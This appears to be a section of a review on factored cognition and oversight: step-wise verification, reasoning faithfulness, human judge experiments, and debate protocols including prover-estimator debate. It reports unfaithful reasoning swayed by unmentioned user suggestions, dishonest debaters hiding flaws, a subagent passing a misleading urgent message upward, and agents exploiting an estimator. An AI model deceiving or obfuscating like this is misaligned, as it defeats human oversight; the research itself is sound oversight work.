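The most extreme test of decomposition uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves. Reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed completely beyond that. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the small model GPT-4.1 mini to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

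Their system, MAKER, uses separate model calls for each move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER samples several answers and accepts one when it leads all others by three votes. It throws away any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

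The mathematics explains why such a small lead is enough. Suppose that each answer is correct with probability p, that errors are independent, and that all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the probability of getting all s steps right is

P = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−s)

If each move has a 0.999 chance of being correct (p = 0.999), the chance of a million correct moves is practically zero without voting (k = 1), about 35 percent when the winning answer must lead by two votes, and about 99.9 percent when it must lead by three. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. Voting on long stretches of moves would work much less well, because separate runs seldom agree on a whole sequence, and the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

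Splitting work into small steps lets a program correct each step before the next one depends on it, a benefit Ought's case studies didn't test. But the puzzle suits the method unusually well, because the steps are all alike, each has one correct answer, and Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy. They describe their result as about execution, not insight, and leave open whether some important problems can't feasibly be split this way. Even on this puzzle, errors weren't perfectly independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. In a literature review, a misleading abstract could easily fool every voter in the same way.

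### Automating the workflow

Ought hoped that models would eventually take over splitting tasks, analysing errors and improving programs, while people could still in principle understand how the programs reached their answers. *GEPA* (2025) describes a method that does part of this. A model reads the traces of a program with several model calls, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompts. With the small model Qwen3-8B, this beat GRPO, the training method behind DeepSeek-R1, by an average of 6 percent across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. Reading traces can therefore compete with training on outcomes in some settings, although *GEPA* also uses final scores to decide which prompts to keep.

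Outcome training can also improve decomposition. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to split up long texts by rewarding only its final answers. After training on texts of 64,000 tokens, it could handle harder versions with a million tokens. Both methods leave a trace that people can read, but neither requires anyone to approve the steps.

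## Does splitting up a task help a supervisor catch a model's mistakes?

The Primer's chapters on verifiers start from the observation that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. In their recipe, Stuhlmüller and colleagues show GPT-3 a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and record the probability GPT-3 assigns to "Yes". For 2 + 2, that probability is 0.995 when the proposed answer is 4 and 0.001 when it is 5.

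### The cookie problem

A harder example comes from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Beth bakes four times two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally, so each person gets 6. GPT-3 gives the bare answer "6" a probability of 0.07, which rises to 0.32 when the reasoning is written out. The next recipe splits this reasoning into four steps and checks each one in a separate call. In each call, the model receives the question and the steps so far, and judges whether the latest step is correct, assuming that the previous ones are.

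| Step | Probability of being correct |
|---|---|
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies | 0.76 |
| 12 × 8 = 96 cookies | 0.57 |
| 96 / 16 = 6 cookies each | 0.51 |
| The final answer is 6 | 0.83 |

Because each score assumes that the earlier steps are right, their product estimates the chance that the whole chain is right:

0.76 × 0.57 × 0.51 × 0.83 = 0.18

All four steps are correct, so splitting the solution made GPT-3's verdict worse. It gave the second and third steps the lowest scores. As an exercise, the Primer suggests having a model redo the steps that are wrong. Here the first candidate would be the correct step 96 / 16 = 6. A supervisor mainly needs wrong steps to score lower than right ones, but the chapter doesn't test this because it never runs the step checker on a flawed solution.

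A second exercise is to explain how anyone can be confident in an answer if neither checking it directly nor checking many steps gives a high probability that it is right. Better verifiers help only to a limited extent, because even if each step of a 100-step argument has a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is 37 percent. One remedy is to make each step far more reliable, as Meyerson and colleagues did by voting on every move in the Towers of Hanoi, but this depends on the votes not sharing the same errors.

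Another approach is to use arguments that still work when a few steps are wrong. Suppose a conclusion rests on five independent pieces of evidence, each with an 80 percent chance of being correct. The chance that all five are correct is 33 percent, but the chance that at least three are is 94 percent. A supervisor can therefore have confidence in a long argument if it needs only most of its parts to be correct. Such arguments are common in empirical science, but a proof can't work this way if every line depends on the one before.

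### Checking a summary claim by claim

Summaries suit separate checks because a supervisor can compare each claim with the source without relying on the other claims. In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) describe a program they built for this at Elicit. One prompt splits a summary into claims, and further prompts estimate the probability that the source supports each one. The program multiplies these probabilities, treating the claims as independent, and uses the product to decide whether the summary contains a hallucination (a claim the source doesn't support).

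"Factored Verification" tested whether models catch more errors in a summary when they check each claim separately. It used 4,000 items from HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs each document with one faithful summary and one containing a subtle hallucination. ChatGPT was right 61.2 percent of the time when it reasoned about the summary as a whole, 63.3 percent when it listed and checked all the claims in one prompt, and 71.2 percent when each claim had its own prompt. Most of ChatGPT's gain came from separating the checks. GPT-4 barely improved, from 75.5 percent when it reasoned about the whole summary to 76.2 percent with separate checks.

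George and Stuhlmüller then had four models summarise sets of eight abstracts, using 200 real search queries from Elicit. To save money, they treated each sentence as a claim and checked it only against the abstracts it cited. The program turned its objections into a critique, which the model used to revise its summary.

| Model | Estimated hallucinations per summary | After revision |
|---|---|---|
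| ChatGPT | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Claude 2 | 1.55 | 0.95 |
| Claude Instant | 1.57 | 1.24 |

When GPT-4 instead looked for false claims in its whole summary and then revised it, the number of detected hallucinations rose from 1.55 to 2.13.

George and Stuhlmüller inspected about 100 of GPT-4's verdicts and agreed with only 66 percent of the "unsupported" ones, so the estimates are two-thirds of the program's figures. They applied the same correction to all four models, before and after revision, although the rate of false alarms may differ between them. The program was also used to measure the improvement from its own critiques, so some of the drop may come from wording that passes its check.

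The inspection is more relevant to human oversight than the scores are. In one summary, GPT-4 wrote that a study found shorter waiting times for certain patients, but the abstract said only that the study investigated this question. George and Stuhlmüller say they would probably have missed many such errors without the critiques, so the separate checks helped people who already knew the field. Non-expert contractors agreed with one another on only 38 percent of unsupported claims. George and Stuhlmüller also found that GPT-4 was right every time it called a claim supported. But if people tend to miss subtle errors that nobody points out, their agreement with these verdicts is weak evidence that GPT-4 missed nothing.

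### Do the stated steps produce the answer?

A supervisor can check a summary without knowing how the model wrote it. Process supervision is more demanding because it depends on faithfulness, or how closely the stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. If a model chose its answer for some other reason, a supervisor can approve every step and learn nothing about why it gave that answer.

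*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of getting a model to reason, using 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets. In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one call. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them, still in one call. Factored decomposition answers each subquestion in its own call, as the Primer's amplification recipe does. Unlike in that recipe, the model also uses the answers to update its list of subquestions until it has the information it needs to answer the original question.

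| Measure | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one call | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (percent) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that change after a mistake is added (percent) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy under biased prompts (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

For the second row, Radhakrishnan and colleagues removed the later steps and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. A higher score means that the model needed more of its reasoning. For the third, the model inserted a mistake into one step, rewrote the steps after it and answered again. Both tests suggest that the answer depends more on the written steps when the model answers each subquestion in a separate call. This helps a supervisor who checks the steps, because a wrong step is more likely to affect the answer,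 but it also makes an undetected mistake more likely to spoil the answer. If the answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted, the model may have ignored its reasoning or corrected the mistake in the later steps.

The fourth row averages two tests with very different results. In one, the user always suggests a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points with chain of thought and by 9.2 with factored decomposition, and the model never mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning. In the other, the correct answer to every example in the prompt was "A". This hardly affected any of the three methods. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points with chain of thought and rose by 2.1 with factored decomposition, probably by chance. The useful evidence on bias therefore comes from the suggested-answer test. Factored decomposition answers the subquestions in separate calls that leave out the suggestion, but the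 calls that choose the subquestions and give the final answer still include the user's question, which may explain the remaining drop.

Factored decomposition got about 218 of the 1,200 questions wrong, compared with 168 for chain of thought. A supervisor would have to catch about 50 more errors with decomposition to reach the same number of right answers. More faithful steps might make this possible, but the experiment had no supervisors, so it did not test whether they would. It also covered only one model, fine-tuned from the same base as Claude 1.3, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues say that training a model to answer by decomposition might change the trade-off.

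### Judges who see one step

Ought (2020) put people in the supervisor's position more than two years before the Primer. An expert on its staff read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then made the best case for the claim, supporting each subclaim with short quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes as rebuttals. Each participant saw one step of the argument, such as a subclaim with its quotes, and estimated how likely that step was to hold.

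The analysis covers 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with 2,722 judgments. At least four people judged each step. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance.

| Version of the argument | False claims accepted | Share of true claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and quotes | 2 | 36% | 65% |
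| Claim, subclaims and quotes | 1 | 42% | 69% |

With subclaims, the method accepted only one false claim, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the settings for these results after seeing the data. For the version with subclaims, the settings were so strict that one very sceptical judge could get an argument rejected. With a more moderate rule, the extra layer of subclaims made no clear difference, and accuracy dropped to just under 60 percent. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51 percent.

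Under the moderate rule, nine false claims passed, and in eight of these cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One of the false claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic take on history. Each subclaim seemed relevant, and the second expert couldn't point out the gap because rebuttals could contain only quotes.

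In another case, the claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the quotes called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but no short passage made this clear, only details scattered across the review. Keeping the rest of the text from a judge can remove a misleading suggestion, but it can also remove the information that shows a step is wrong, a drawback the faithfulness experiment doesn't measure.

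Ought lists further problems with the design. The same expert wrote both the claim and the argument for it, some participants judged several steps of the same argument, and the instructions changed slightly during the experiment. The experiment shows that people can sometimes find the weak step in an argument without seeing the whole argument, but it gives no reason to think they do so reliably.

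### Problems that do not split, and programs that do

Some critics of factored cognition argue that most hard problems can't be split well. Production lines and competitive markets divide up work successfully, but people had to find those divisions, and many problems have no known way to be divided. This is especially a problem for schemes that split every problem recursively, because one subproblem that can't be split well can ruin the result. Critics also point to human organisations, which struggle to coordinate even with only about 20 people who broadly want the same thing.

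Defenders reply that organisations suffer mainly from conflicting interests, whereas copies of one model could share a goal and provide almost unlimited labour. This only partly answers the objection, because finding which part of a project caused a failure is difficult even among people who agree on the goal. In a large tree, persuasive answers may also be more likely to reach the top than true ones. If an agent near the bottom ignores its question and returns an urgent, convincing message for the top, the agents above may keep passing it on. Testing subanswers against experiments would help, but many can't be tested this way.

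Zhang and colleagues found that splitting up maths problems helped only when people supplied hints, which fits the view that finding a good split is often the hard part. But oversight doesn't require splitting a problem completely. Factored Verification is useful even though nobody has split up the research described in the abstracts. The objection is more serious for anyone who wants to supervise all of a system's work this way, since the parts that don't split may be the ones where people most need help.

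Another objection is that a system made of understandable parts may not be understandable as a whole. If we know what outcome a model was trained for and in what environment, we may be able to predict its behaviour better than that of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of code. Both can fail badly on unusual inputs, but it is easier to search for such inputs with software when the system is a trained model. On this view, people should spend their limited time on specifying outcomes better.

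The placebo study partly answers this objection, because its traces revealed a useless branch that the program's high score had hidden. But that program was small, and its developers had the right answers. The objection seems strong for large programs with good tests, and much weaker for questions with no measurable outcome to specify, such as the long-term effects of a policy.

### When nobody can find the flawed step

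A further objection is that even a careful checker may miss mistakes after a problem has been split. In tests of debate with human debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They had no solution, and thought the problem might also limit iterated amplification.

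For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a very large number is prime when it is actually the product of two primes. The debater divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. The opponent can quickly test whether the number is prime and find that it isn't, so both debaters know that some interval contains a factor. But no known method can efficiently find which one, because that would require factoring the number, and much of modern encryption relies on this being hard. The opponent can only guess, and each further round of splitting makes a correct guess less likely.

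Checking steps separately can fail even when every score is reasonable. If one of an argument's 100 subclaims is false and nobody knows which, a reasonable score for each is a 99 percent probability of being true. Multiplying these scores gives the argument a 37 percent chance of being right, although it is certainly wrong.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose different rules that remove the need to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, gives an answer and splits it into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, assigns probabilities to the subclaims and to combinations of them, so he can say that exactly one is false without saying which. Alice then chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim. After d rounds of splitting, a human judges the last claim directly.

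Alice earns a reward for finding errors in Bob's numbers, and Bob loses whatever she gains. With k counting down to 0 in the final round, her reward in each round is

reward = ρ^(−k) · a · (v − p)

Here p is Bob's earlier probability for the current claim. Alice sets a to 1 if she thinks p is too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The program gets v by drawing answers to the new subclaims from Bob's probabilities and working out whether they make the current claim true (1) or false (0). In the final round, v is the human's verdict. The number ρ measures how fragile the argument is, and dividing by its powers makes later rounds count for more.

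Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice will most likely pick a true one, where his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, so she gains little from hiding the flaw. She could collect a larger reward if she knew where Bob's estimates were badly wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about this game. An honest Alice who can answer all her own subclaims, and whose argument is stable, can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. And for any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computation than she does and holds her average reward to at most

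(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an error term that Bob can shrink with more computation. Lying therefore lowers the most she can expect. If training reaches the right equilibrium, she answers almost all questions correctly.

Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug found that it works, and two-thirds did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this majority, so ρ is 4. For a true claim that needs all q of its subclaims, ρ equals q, which removes most of the advantage over guessing where the flaw is. The chain and the majority in the earlier example with five pieces of evidence differ in the same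 way.

A true but fragile argument can lose under these rules, because Bob can't tell it apart from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as erring on the side of safety. Ought's strict rule for film reviews had a similar effect. Bob's computation also stays modest only when each round has few subclaims. The bound on it contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten.

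The first preprint had an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects it by defining stability using each subclaim's overall probability instead of its probability given the other subclaims. The proof still assumes that Alice and Bob have similar abilities and that the human's final verdicts are right. In the discussion of the post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving agreed that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob couldn't defend against, and that systematic human bias remains a big issue.

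In the same discussion, Barnes praised the mathematics but said it shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, because it doesn't solve her original examples. She thought the problem might be rare in practice, or that perhaps the honest debaters in her experiments should have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed with her overall assessment and wanted more experiments with people.

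In a later experiment, Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) found that trained agents in prover-estimator games settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens at equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will reach it.
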